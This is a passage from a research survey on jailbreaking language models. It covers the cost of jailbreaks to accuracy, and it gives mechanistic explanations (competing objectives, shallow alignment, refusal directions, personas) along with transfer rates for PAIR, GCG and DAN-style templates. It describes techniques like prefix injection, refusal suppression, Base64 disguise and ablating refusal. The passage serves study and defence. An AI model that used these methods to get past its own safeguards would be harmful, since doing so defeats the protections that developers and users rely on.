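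StrongREJECT still can't establish that an answer is correct. A confident set of instructions with one crucial mistake may be both specific and convincing, and the language model doing the scoring may not know enough to notice. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics or biology questions, either through an instruction in the system prompt or through further training, and then used jailbreaks to get answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

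$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

The jailbroken accuracy counts only questions that the model answered, so a refusal doesn't add to the tax.

PAIR's tax reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-70B originally got 93.9% of these right, so a tax of 91% leaves it with about 8%. On the hardest competition problems, PAIR's tax was above 80%. Simply adding an instruction to answer the forbidden questions restored the model's full accuracy, so it could still do the mathematics, and something about PAIR's prompts was causing the errors.

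The attacker model may have caused some of the wrong answers, because PAIR rewrites the request and changing even one number in a mathematics problem can change its answer. To address this, Nikolić and colleagues also ran a version in which they told the attacker model to leave the question alone and change only the text around it. A request for a phishing email can be reworded much more loosely without changing its meaning, so the 91% figure is a poor guide to how much PAIR lowers the quality of answers to typical harmful requests.

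Another of their experiments relied on a model's real safety training. They reworded mathematics problems to be about subjects like bombs and drug trafficking, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. PAIR and TAP then got answers to more than 99% of the questions. The largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%, measured against problems about unicorns and magic potions to allow for the effect of strange wording.

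Nikolić and colleagues tested Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the larger models lost no less accuracy when jailbroken. Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reached the opposite conclusion about the company's models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its original accuracy, while the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest thinking setting. The researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less useful to an attacker.

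The two studies used very different jailbreaks. Nineteen of the 28 in the Anthropic study disguise the text with a cipher, and stronger models were better at decoding it. The 28 don't include PAIR or any other jailbreak that needs a language model to write it, so PAIR's jailbreak tax on Opus 4.6 could be higher or lower than the average.

The results are more informative about fixed templates like DAN. Under jailbreaks without ciphers, which included role-play, every model above Haiku 4.5 lost less than 10% of its accuracy on average. Longer jailbreaks generally reduced accuracy more, and accuracy fell more on questions that required more reasoning than on those that tested recall. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 on a multi-step task, using a version of the model without the usual refusals, the average loss was 40%. A jailbroken model that still answers exam questions well may therefore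 be much worse at long tasks.

### Conversations that the target remembers

PAIR sends each prompt to its target as the start of a new conversation. Chao and colleagues left multi-turn conversations for future work, so their success rates don't cover an attacker who starts with a harmless question and gradually moves towards the real request. They also don't cover one who gets a vague answer and asks for more detail, which is how most people use a chatbot. DAN's users relied on earlier messages too, since they could send a short reminder when the model slipped out of character.

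Keeping earlier turns in the target's context could make a jailbreak easier or harder. The target may continue in a direction it has already accepted, but it may also be more likely to refuse after an earlier refusal. PAIR avoids the second effect because it sends each prompt to the target without the earlier turns.

A second turn can also improve the answer. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question. Five of them used two turns, for example by having the model reason first and then give its final answer. No single way was best for more than 20% of the jailbreaks, so judging a jailbreak by one reply to one wording can underestimate what an attacker could get from it.

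Single-turn and multi-turn attacks are hard to compare fairly because success can be counted per message or per conversation. Ninety messages could be 90 separate attempts or 18 conversations of five turns each. If one of those conversations succeeds on its last turn, the success rate is one in 18 per conversation but one in 90 per message. If a study gives both attacks 90 conversations, the multi-turn attacker can send five times as many messages, and some of its advantage might come from the extra tries.

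Attacks that take several turns are also harder to judge. PAIR's judge reads one prompt and one reply, but an attacker can spread a request over several turns so that no single reply looks harmful. The judge would then have to read the whole conversation and decide whether the replies together provide what the attacker wanted. Error rates measured on single replies, like those for Llama Guard and GPT-4, wouldn't show how well a judge can do that.

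## Why do these prompts get past safety training?

Researchers have attributed jailbreaks to what training rewards, which kinds of prompt it covers, how far into a reply its effects reach, and how a model represents a prompt internally. These explanations overlap, and most of the experiments behind them used neither DAN nor PAIR. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) called the reasons safeguards fail "insufficiently understood".

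### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues proposed the two best-known explanations in 2023. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a jailbreak prompt can make them conflict.

One simple attack, called prefix injection, tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, harmless phrase. Developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to write the phrase. A refusal would then be an odd continuation, because ordinary text rarely goes straight from enthusiasm to an apology. Another attack, refusal suppression, bans apologies, disclaimers and words like "cannot", which removes the usual ways of starting a refusal.

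Wei and colleagues tested about 30 attacks on 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered 3% of the plain requests. Refusal suppression raised this to 25%, but reversing its rules to encourage apologies lowered the rate to zero. Prefix injection succeeded on 22% of requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was "Hello!". The prefix injection result is weaker evidence because the difference is only seven requests against two.

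The paper applies the same explanation to DAN. The template exploits instruction following through its many instructions about the character, and text prediction through the label that must open the character's answer. The researchers didn't test DAN itself, but they tested four popular role-play templates from Jailbreak Chat that work similarly. AIM, the template that Yu and colleagues later analyzed part by part, succeeded on 97% of requests against GPT-3.5 and 75% against GPT-4.

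Another of the four, Evil Confidant, never worked on GPT-4 when sent as an ordinary message. When the researchers put it in the system prompt, which a normal user can't edit, it succeeded on 53% of requests. This fits the idea of competing objectives, since a model trained to give more weight to the operator's instructions should be less likely to refuse them.

Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't remove the conflict. The training objective for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, rewarded good replies but also penalised the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. So even while the model was learning to be safe, its training traded safety against other goals.

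### Mismatched generalisation

The second explanation is that pretraining, the first stage of training, covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore understand prompts unlike any it learned to refuse. The clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned to read it, but its safety training probably included few harmful requests written that way. Encoding both the request and the answer succeeded against GPT-4 on 34% of requests. GPT-3.5 couldn't follow the encoded instructions well enough, and 91% of its replies were unclear, so in this case the more capable model was easier to jailbreak.

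Wei and colleagues apply this explanation to codes, but also to synonyms for sensitive words, unusual output formats and requests for an article in the style of a particular website. Although DAN and PAIR normally use readable language, a request that PAIR has hidden in a story could be unfamiliar in the same way.

The table applies both explanations to the parts of a role-play template. Wei and colleagues explained the character instructions and the opening label this way, and their experiments on refusal suppression support the explanation for the ban on refusing. The last two rows are inferences.

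| Part of the template | Likely weakness |
|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for playing the character | Competing objectives: following instructions against refusing |
| Ban on refusals, apologies and warnings | Competing objectives: following instructions against refusing |
| Label that must open the character's answer | Competing objectives: continuing text plausibly against refusing |
| Points and threats | Competing objectives, if they have any effect |
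| Long fictional or technical frame around a short request | Mismatched generalisation, if safety training included few such prompts |

The best evidence that coverage matters for role-play comes from Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. AIM succeeded on none of the 32 requests. The paper's text says every role-play attack had a 0% success rate, but its results show that one "developer mode" template succeeded on three requests, or 9%. Claude also refused a harmless control question inside these templates, so it had evidently learned to refuse the templates whatever request they contained.

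That training didn't protect Claude from other attacks. At least one attack worked for each of the 32 requests, on both Claude and GPT-4. Combining techniques was especially effective on Claude. Prefix injection alone succeeded on none of the requests, refusal suppression on 16% and Base64 on 38%, but a prompt that combined all three succeeded on 66%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this idea by hypothesizing that a model may resist several techniques separately and still fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination differs more from its safety training.

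The two explanations are hard to separate for the kind of prompt PAIR generates. For example, PAIR might present a harmful request as material for a class. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy* both classify an educational pretext as a case of competing objectives, because it appeals to the model's training to be helpful. But the pretext might also work because safety training included too few requests of that kind. Anyone can attribute a prompt's success to a gap in training after the fact, so this second explanation is only informative if we can use it to predict which prompts will work. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, and they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

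### Shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply in the models they studied. They call this shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B, for example, began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with either "I cannot" or "I apologize".

A short calculation shows why training might stop there. The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

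$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

If training reduces the probability of a compliant opening to almost zero, the whole harmful reply becomes very unlikely, even if the model would readily finish it once started. Ordinary training data does little to change how the model continues after such an opening, because people writing example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model produces itself, so once nearly all of them open with a refusal, the model is rarely penalised for what it would write after a different opening.

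To test this, Qi and colleagues supplied the beginning of a harmful answer and let Llama-2-7B continue. They then trained the model further on 256 harmful requests, paired with replies that start harmfully but switch to a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The rates below are shares of requests.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Original model | After deeper training |
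|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, requests from the researchers' own list | 36.5% | 18.4% |

This is good causal evidence for attacks that force the opening of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found something similar with a different training method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged across three models. The models also became more robust when an attacker supplied the first words.

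Shallow alignment partly explains why DAN works, because the label it requires moves the model past the point where it would normally refuse. The paired-answer format also makes the model start again after a refusal. One of the templates that Wei and colleagues tested used a related trick, asking for a rant about content policy before the real answer. It succeeded on 97% of requests against GPT-3.5.

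Shallow alignment explains less about PAIR. The attacker model tries to elicit an agreeable opening, but with only query access it can't write that opening itself, so the target generates its own first token. If the target begins a story instead of a refusal, shallow alignment explains why it keeps going, but not why the rewritten prompt led to a different first token than the plain request did.

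Deeper training might still help against PAIR if the model could stop when its answer became harmful. Qi and colleagues didn't test it against PAIR or role-play templates. GCG still worked on about 18% of requests from their own list after the extra training, which suggests that the defense has limits.

A model that continues a harmful reply may still hold information about the harm that it doesn't use while writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of replies and examined the model's internal state at that point. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart from that state as the replies got longer. The state at the last ordinary token gave a much weaker signal.

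### A direction for refusal

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a direction in this space that controls refusal in several open chat models.

To find such a direction, researchers compare average activations. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which repeated the method on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, used a set $\mathcal{R}$ of prompts that the model refused and a set $\mathcal{N}$ that it didn't:

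$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{R}} h(x) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{N}} h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen token and layer. The 2024 paper removed the component along this direction from every layer and every token. The models then stopped refusing most of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Because the researchers changed the activations directly, this shows that the direction affects refusal and doesn't merely accompany it.

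However, refusal is probably more complex than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of unclear or impossible requests. Adding any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything, but removing one left other components of refusal in place. The paper concludes that the different kinds of refusal share a core, and that each also has its own features, which mostly affect how the model words the refusal.

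These interventions show how someone with the model's weights can switch off refusal, but a prompt might work differently. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) investigated this by extracting a vector from the model's activations for each of several types of jailbreak. Adding or subtracting one type's vector during processing also prevented other types of jailbreak. The paper takes this as a sign of a shared mechanism. However, the change may simply have made the model more inclined to refuse, which would block many attacks however they worked.

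The same paper found that successful jailbreaks weakened the internal signal of harmfulness in most of the models it studied. Other work suggests that this signal can survive a jailbreak. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, and *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) both describe 2025 experiments in which Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal. Information about harm appeared at the tokens of the request, and information about refusing at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks weakened refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

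Both findings may be right, but for different prompts. A DAN template usually leaves the user's question in plain words at the end, so the model probably registers the harm but still fails to refuse. PAIR rewrites the question itself, so the model may register less harm. If so, the harmfulness signal should drop more under PAIR than under DAN on the same model.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) offer a small piece of evidence about PAIR in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*. They asked Llama-2-7B to state the intent of a request for bomb-making instructions, and removed parts of the prompt one at a time to measure each part's effect on the model's prediction. In the plain request, the words "build" and "bomb" accounted for 58% of the total effect. In a PAIR version, which added about 130 tokens before and after the request, the corresponding words accounted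 for only 21% and the added text for 67%.

Some of that drop is automatic, because the shares must add up to 100% and were split across more text. But when the researchers swapped the passages before and after the request, the added text's share fell to 49% even though its length hadn't changed, so its content and arrangement mattered too. This result comes from one prompt on one old model, and it doesn't show that the shift in influence caused the jailbreak.

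### Personas

Another possible explanation is that the role-play template moves the model away from the character its developer trained it to play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested this on three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles and recorded its average activations in each. The difference between the model's normal activations and its average across roles gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Roles like reviewer and consultant lie near the assistant end, and roles like bard and ghost lie near the other.

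The researchers then used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assigned the model a persona likely to cooperate, such as an extremist asked about sabotage. These prompts produced harmful replies 65.3–88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same kinds of question without a persona. Steering the models towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful replies. The models mostly still answered, but suggested something harmless, such as a boycott instead of sabotage. Steering away from the assistant end slightly increased harmful replies.

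A gentler intervention, activation capping, only acts when the model moves too far from its usual character:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the activation $h$ lies along it, and $\tau$ is the minimum allowed. The intervention raises activations that fall below the minimum up to it and leaves the rest unchanged. On Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. This is strong evidence that leaving the assistant character helps these jailbreaks succeed. Either the remaining 40% or so of harmful replies had some other cause, or the intervention was too weak to stop them.

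Leaving the assistant character isn't harmful in itself. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to play a role while answering an innocent question, then asked it a harmful one. The further the model was from the assistant end after the first answer, the more often its second answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the demon role led to more harmful answers than the angel role, though both were about equally far from the assistant end. Yu and colleagues likewise found, when they edited AIM, that the character's lack of scruples mattered much more than its name.

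The axis also existed, in a simpler form, before the models were trained as assistants. Steering these earlier versions of Gemma or Llama along it made them write more like helpful professionals. Assistant training therefore seems to select and strengthen a character that the model could already produce, leaving other characters available to a template like DAN. In longer conversations, a model's position on the axis depended much more on the user's latest message than on its previous position. That would help explain why DAN users had to keep reminding ChatGPT to stay in character, though Lu and colleagues didn't study DAN.

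Personas can explain many of PAIR's successes on Vicuna, where most of the working prompts used role-play. They are a less natural explanation for prompts that use logic or appeals to authority, which worked better than role-play in some of Maple and colleagues' tests. Those prompts can give the model a reason to help while leaving it in its assistant role. Nobody has reported whether they also move the model along the axis.

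### Is the flaw in how models represent context?

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, hypothesize that jailbreaks expose a flaw deeper than missing safety examples. They locate it in contextual representations, the activations a model computes for each token based on the text before it, but say the specific mechanism is unknown. Chao and colleagues had a related idea, that PAIR's readable prompts exploit weaknesses shared by models trained on similar data.

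The main evidence comes from an experiment in which one model learned to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. The training also included the imitator's own refusals of harmful requests, to keep it from forgetting how to refuse, but none of the other model's responses to such requests. Afterwards, the two models represented harmless prompts more similarly, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator were more likely to work on the model it had imitated. This would be surprising if jailbreaks only exploited gaps in each model's safety training.

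The result could have other explanations. Along with the representations, the imitator could have learned from the harmless answers how the original model begins its replies and how closely it follows instructions. Jailbreaks exploit these habits, according to the competing-objectives and shallow-alignment explanations. The proposed flaw also may not be separate from mismatched generalisation. If safety training teaches a model to refuse when its activations fall in certain regions, a disguised request whose activations fall outside them is both a problem of representation and a gap in training.

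One could test the claim by giving two copies of the same pretrained model different safety training. If their representations of harmless prompts stayed nearly identical but they were vulnerable to quite different jailbreaks, the safety training would matter more than the shared representations. It would also count against the claim if a model trained on a few kinds of disguise resisted many unrelated ones without any broad change in its representations. Claude v1.3's resistance to role-play shows that training can remove one weakness, but it doesn't settle the question because other attacks still worked.

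### Why fixed templates fade

Mismatched generalisation best predicts that fixed templates will stop working while rewritten requests keep working. Once a template is public, a developer can add examples of it to the safety training, as Anthropic seems to have done with role-play for Claude v1.3. The template's text stays the same, so the model only has to recognise wording it has already seen. PAIR writes a new prompt for each request, and the model can refuse it only if its training carries over to wording it hasn't seen. Franco's 2026 results fit this prediction, since fixed disguises almost never worked on Anthropic's models but PAIR still succeeded on a small share of requests.

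Competing objectives alone would not predict that old templates stop working. If the conflict between helpfulness and refusal were the only cause, a template should keep working for as long as developers train models in the same way. Wei and colleagues observed that the same principles worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but that particular prompts needed changing, which suggests that the conflict persists while familiar ways of exploiting it stop working. Shallow alignment predicts that deeper training will weaken templates that dictate how a response begins, but it makes no clear prediction about rewritten requests. The persona and representation accounts don't by themselves explain why an old character should lose its effect sooner than a new one.

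The pattern has other possible causes. A company can block a known template with a filter, without retraining the model, and PAIR gets many more attempts than a fixed prompt. A fairer test would compare old templates with newly written ones on the same model, with the same number of attempts for each. If mismatched generalisation is the cause, the new templates should do better at first and lose their advantage once developers have trained on them.

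## Why does a prompt that breaks one model often fail on another?

A jailbreak prompt can fail on a second model because that model refuses nearly everything, or because the prompt depended on a quirk of the first. Both causes lower the transfer rate, the share of prompts found on one model (the source) that also work on another. Chao and colleagues measured transfer for PAIR by sending the prompts that had broken GPT-4 and Vicuna to the other models in their study. They did the same with the GCG suffixes that had broken Vicuna.

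The paper gives only percentages, but they are consistent with whole numbers of prompts. The second column below shows how many of the 100 requests PAIR found a jailbreak for when run directly against each model.

| New target | Direct search (of 100) | PAIR prompts from GPT-4 (of 48) | PAIR prompts from Vicuna (of 88) | GCG suffixes from Vicuna (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88 | 34 (71%) | – | – |
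| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 31 (65%) | 46 (52%) | 32 (57%) |
| Gemini | 73 | 21 (44%) | 22 (25%) | 2 (4%) |
| GPT-4 | 48 | – | 24 (27%) | 2 (4%) |
| Llama-2 | 4 | 1 (2%) | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| Claude 1 | 3 | 1 (2%) | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom three rows provide little evidence about transfer. Llama-2 and the Claude models resisted almost every prompt, including those that PAIR wrote for them, so a prompt written for another model was very unlikely to work.

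Gemini is more informative because PAIR broke it easily when attacking it directly. PAIR failed on only 27 requests there, so at least 61 of the 88 requests that it broke on Vicuna were also breakable on Gemini. But only 22 of the prompts that broke Vicuna worked on Gemini. So for at least 39 requests, Gemini refused the prompt that broke Vicuna but answered a different PAIR prompt. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives at least 12 such requests.

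### Was the transfer "strong"?

Chao and colleagues describe PAIR's transferability as strong, and their table supports this when transferred prompts are compared with untested ones. When PAIR searched Gemini directly, its successful searches took 23.5 queries on average, so even in those searches only about one prompt in 24 worked. Prompts that had already broken Vicuna worked on Gemini about one time in four. The comparison is rough, since hard requests use up most of the queries in a search, but a sixfold difference is large enough to take seriously.

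Transferred prompts also require fewer queries to the target model. Sending Vicuna's 88 prompts to GPT-4 took one query each and produced 24 jailbreaks, or fewer than four queries per jailbreak. The direct search on GPT-4 used about 120 queries per jailbreak, if every failed search ran to its limit of 90. An attacker can run Vicuna privately, so OpenAI would see only the 88 finished prompts.

Transferring prompts from Vicuna was a poor substitute for searching the target model directly. Vicuna's prompts jailbroke GPT-4 on 24 requests, half of the 48 that PAIR reached by searching GPT-4 itself. On Gemini they worked for 22 requests, less than a third of the 73 from direct search. They came close only on GPT-3.5, with 46 requests against 51.

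The table lacks a control for the GPT-3.5 figures: how many of the same requests the model would have answered without a jailbreak. In HarmBench, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the version used here, answered a third of plain requests, so it may have answered some of the 46 without the jailbreak prompt. Llama Guard's errors can also make the measured transfer rate too low. It sometimes labels a harmless reply a jailbreak, so some prompts that seem to fail on a second model may never have worked on Vicuna.

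PAIR's prompts transferred better than GCG's, which is part of the case for PAIR. The difference is clear on GPT-4 and Gemini, where only two of 56 GCG suffixes worked. But these suffixes were optimised on Vicuna alone, whereas Zou and colleagues had optimised theirs over several models at once to improve transfer. Comparisons on commercial models can also mix transfer with direct attack. *GUARD*, for example, tested GCG on GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 with suffixes from Llama-2-7B, whereas PAIR could search those models directly. A gap between the two attacks in such a test reflects access as well as prompt quality.

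### Templates that worked on every chatbot of 2023

Hand-written templates provide the best evidence that a jailbreak can work almost as well on another model. People wrote most of them for ChatGPT. On FlowGPT, a website that required uploaders to name the model their prompt was for, 90% of the jailbreak prompts were for GPT-3.5 and under 3% for GPT-4. But when Shen and colleagues tried 55 templates on four models from other developers, the most effective template for each model succeeded in 91–97% of attempts.

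Each of these figures is the score of the best of 55 templates on that model, picked after the results were known, so they don't describe one template that worked everywhere. PaLM 2's best template came from the Advanced group, while Dolly's and Vicuna's came from the Toxic group, whose templates demand profanity in every sentence. ChatGLM's came from neither. An attacker who knew only how the templates did on ChatGPT couldn't have been sure of picking these. Still, in both the Advanced and the Toxic group, the best template on each of the six models scored at least 86%, so a few tries with well-known templates would probably have been enough.

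The average template avoids this selection problem. The next table gives success rates per attempt for two kinds of question, with no template and with the average template.

| Model | Illegal activity: plain | Illegal activity: template | Physical harm: plain | Physical harm: template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.3% | 51.7% | 11.3% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4 | 1.3% | 54.4% | 12.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 12.7% | 49.3% | 26.0% | 32.2% |
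| ChatGLM-6B | 11.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 63.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.7% | 52.6% | 20.0% | 59.5% |
| Dolly-7B | 77.3% | 77.2% | 90.7% | 89.4% |

Five models refused most plain questions about illegal activity, but with jailbreak templates, the success rates on all five were within eight points of each other. Templates written for ChatGPT were almost as effective on PaLM 2, ChatGLM and Vicuna. For questions about physical harm, the templates still worked well on ChatGLM and Vicuna but raised the success rate on PaLM 2 by only six points. Transfer therefore varied with the kind of request as well as with the model.

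The templates carried over so well to Dolly because it had almost no safety training to get past. Vicuna had copied its refusals from ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues list Vicuna as having had no reinforcement learning from human feedback of its own, and attribute its resistance to jailbreaks to fine-tuning on the output of ChatGPT, which had. It is therefore unsurprising that Vicuna shared some of ChatGPT's weaknesses.

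Copying doesn't obviously explain PaLM 2 and ChatGLM, whose developers had applied human feedback themselves. More likely, each company's safety training included few role-play templates, which were only a few months old, and so failed in much the same way. Anthropic had apparently fixed this in Claude v1.3, on which the AIM template never worked.

Later results fit this explanation. Chao and colleagues tested ten of the most successful templates from Jailbreak Chat on the same seven models as PAIR. The average success rate was 56% on Vicuna, 20% on GPT-3.5, 17% on Gemini, 3% on GPT-4 and zero on Llama-2 and both Claude models. By then OpenAI had updated its models, and the templates worked far better on Vicuna than on the chatbot people had written them for. A template that one developer has blocked can still work on other developers' models.

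A template can even fail to transfer between versions of one model. Shen and colleagues found that the average success rate on GPT-3.5 went from 68.5% in March 2023 to 67.1% in June, then fell to 10.3% in November. The best template fell from 99.7% to 47.7% between June and November. The November version also refused to calculate 1 + 1 when the question came inside one of the templates that had stopped working. Something in the new version, possibly a separate safeguard, was therefore reacting to the template rather than the request.

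### Do similar models fall for the same prompts?

Angell and colleagues looked for a general rule to predict when a jailbreak that works on one model will work on another. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests to produce 10,329 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.6, for about two million replies. A language model following the StrongREJECT instructions then scored every reply from 0 to 1.

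From the ten scores they computed two quantities. For a harmful request $p$, its jailbreak version $\tilde p$ and replies $r_1, \dots, r_{10}$ from a model $M$,

$$\mu(\tilde p, M) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathrm{JUDGE}(p, r_j), \qquad \delta(\tilde p, M) = \max_j \mathrm{JUDGE}(p, r_j).$$

The average, $\mu$, is the prompt's strength, and the maximum, $\delta$, measures its success. The prompt counts as successful on the new target if $\delta$ is at least 0.5. For example, a prompt that produces one excellent answer and nine refusals is successful but weak.

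The second ingredient is how similarly two models represent text. Activations from different models can't be compared number by number, because the lists may have different lengths and the same position may mean different things. Angell and colleagues compared neighbourhoods instead. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the activations at the last token, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts whose activations were closest to it. If $G$ is the set of all such neighbour links in one model and $G'$ the set in the other, the similarity is

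$$\frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}.$$

If two models share on average 67 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, their similarity is about 0.5. Few pairs scored higher. Two models with unrelated neighbour lists would share about one neighbour in 100 and score roughly 0.005. Because the prompts are harmless, two models can't get a high score merely by refusing the same things.

The researchers then measured how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

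Pairs of very similar models always had a high AUROC. Dissimilar pairs varied, and some had a high AUROC too. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. High similarity is therefore a good sign that strong prompts will carry over, but they can also carry over between dissimilar models.

A high AUROC doesn't mean that most prompts transfer. If only 50 of the 10,329 inputs succeed on a robust target, and they are the 50 strongest on the source, the AUROC is a perfect 1, even if thousands of other strong prompts fail. The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs, but the researchers averaged the two directions of each pair, which leaves 190 distinct values. Those averages can't show whether prompts transfer better from A to B than from B to A.

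Similar models also tend to come from the same company, which may have used the same safety data for all of them, so shared safety training could explain the correlation. But the imitation experiment in the previous section suggests that similarity itself contributes.

PAIR's results come close to a natural version of that test, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. If imitation improves transfer, prompts developed against Vicuna should work especially well on GPT-3.5, and they did. PAIR's prompts succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 25% on Gemini, although Gemini was easier to break directly. GCG's succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 4% on Gemini. GPT-3.5's readiness to answer plain requests may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of GCG's 53-point gap.

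Another possible reason PAIR's prompts often fail on other models is that PAIR stops at the first prompt that works. That prompt has succeeded only once, with the source model's temperature at 0, so a prompt that barely gets past the source model counts the same as one that would work every time. If stronger prompts transfer better, an attacker who kept searching for prompts that worked repeatedly, or on two models, should get better transfer than PAIR's default provides.

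### Does the hidden intent become visible again?

Lin and colleagues instead explain the failure by the prompt's effect inside each model. They argue that the text an attack adds draws the source model's focus away from the harmful words, but that this effect weakens on a new target, which then detects the intent and refuses.

In the bomb-making request described in the previous section, the text added by PAIR accounted for 67% of the total effect on the source model's prediction of the intent. On the larger Llama-2-13B, that share fell to 43%, while the share of the two harmful words rose from 21% to 36%. The share of a GCG suffix also fell, from 63% to 35%.

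One explanation is that the attack overfits the source model. If a search keeps adjusting a long text until one model complies, the result will depend on how that model responds to those tokens in that order, and another model responds differently. This is plausible for GCG, which adjusts individual tokens using the source model's gradients. PAIR doesn't have that level of control, but its prompts can still suit one model by luck because the search tries many and keeps the one that worked.

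The numbers fit the first half of the account better than the second. The added text did lose influence on the larger model, but that influence didn't go specifically to the harmful words. In the PAIR prompt, the word "a" had 21% of the effect and "bomb" had 18%. With the GCG suffix, "how" counted as much as "build", and "a" as much as "bomb". Lin and colleagues interpret nearly equal shares in a model without safety training as a sign that it can't discern the intent. By that reading, the larger Llama shouldn't have discerned the intent under GCG either, yet they use it as their example of a model recovering the intent.

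They also measured the change in influence across AdvBench, adding up the differences between source and target over all the tokens in a prompt. The unitless total was 12,936 for GCG and 9,265 for PAIR. PAIR's prompts are much longer (about 130 added tokens in the example, against 19 for GCG), so its change per token was probably far smaller. This is consistent with PAIR's better transfer to commercial models, but it doesn't show that the change caused the refusals.

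The same paper reports transfer rates for prompts written against Llama-2-7B. It counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success and separately has GPT-3.5 rate how harmful the replies are, from 1 to 5. These are the results on AdvBench:

| New target | PAIR, no refusal phrase | PAIR, harm score | GCG, no refusal phrase | GCG, harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 56.2% | 1.52 | 1.4% | 1.05 |
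| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 2.42 | 1.7% | 1.05 |
| Vicuna-13B | 79.6% | 1.89 | 92.3% | 3.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.8% | 2.29 | 96.1% | 3.24 |
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 2.16 | 27.2% | 1.80 |
| o1-preview | 72.1% | 1.77 | 43.3% | 1.53 |

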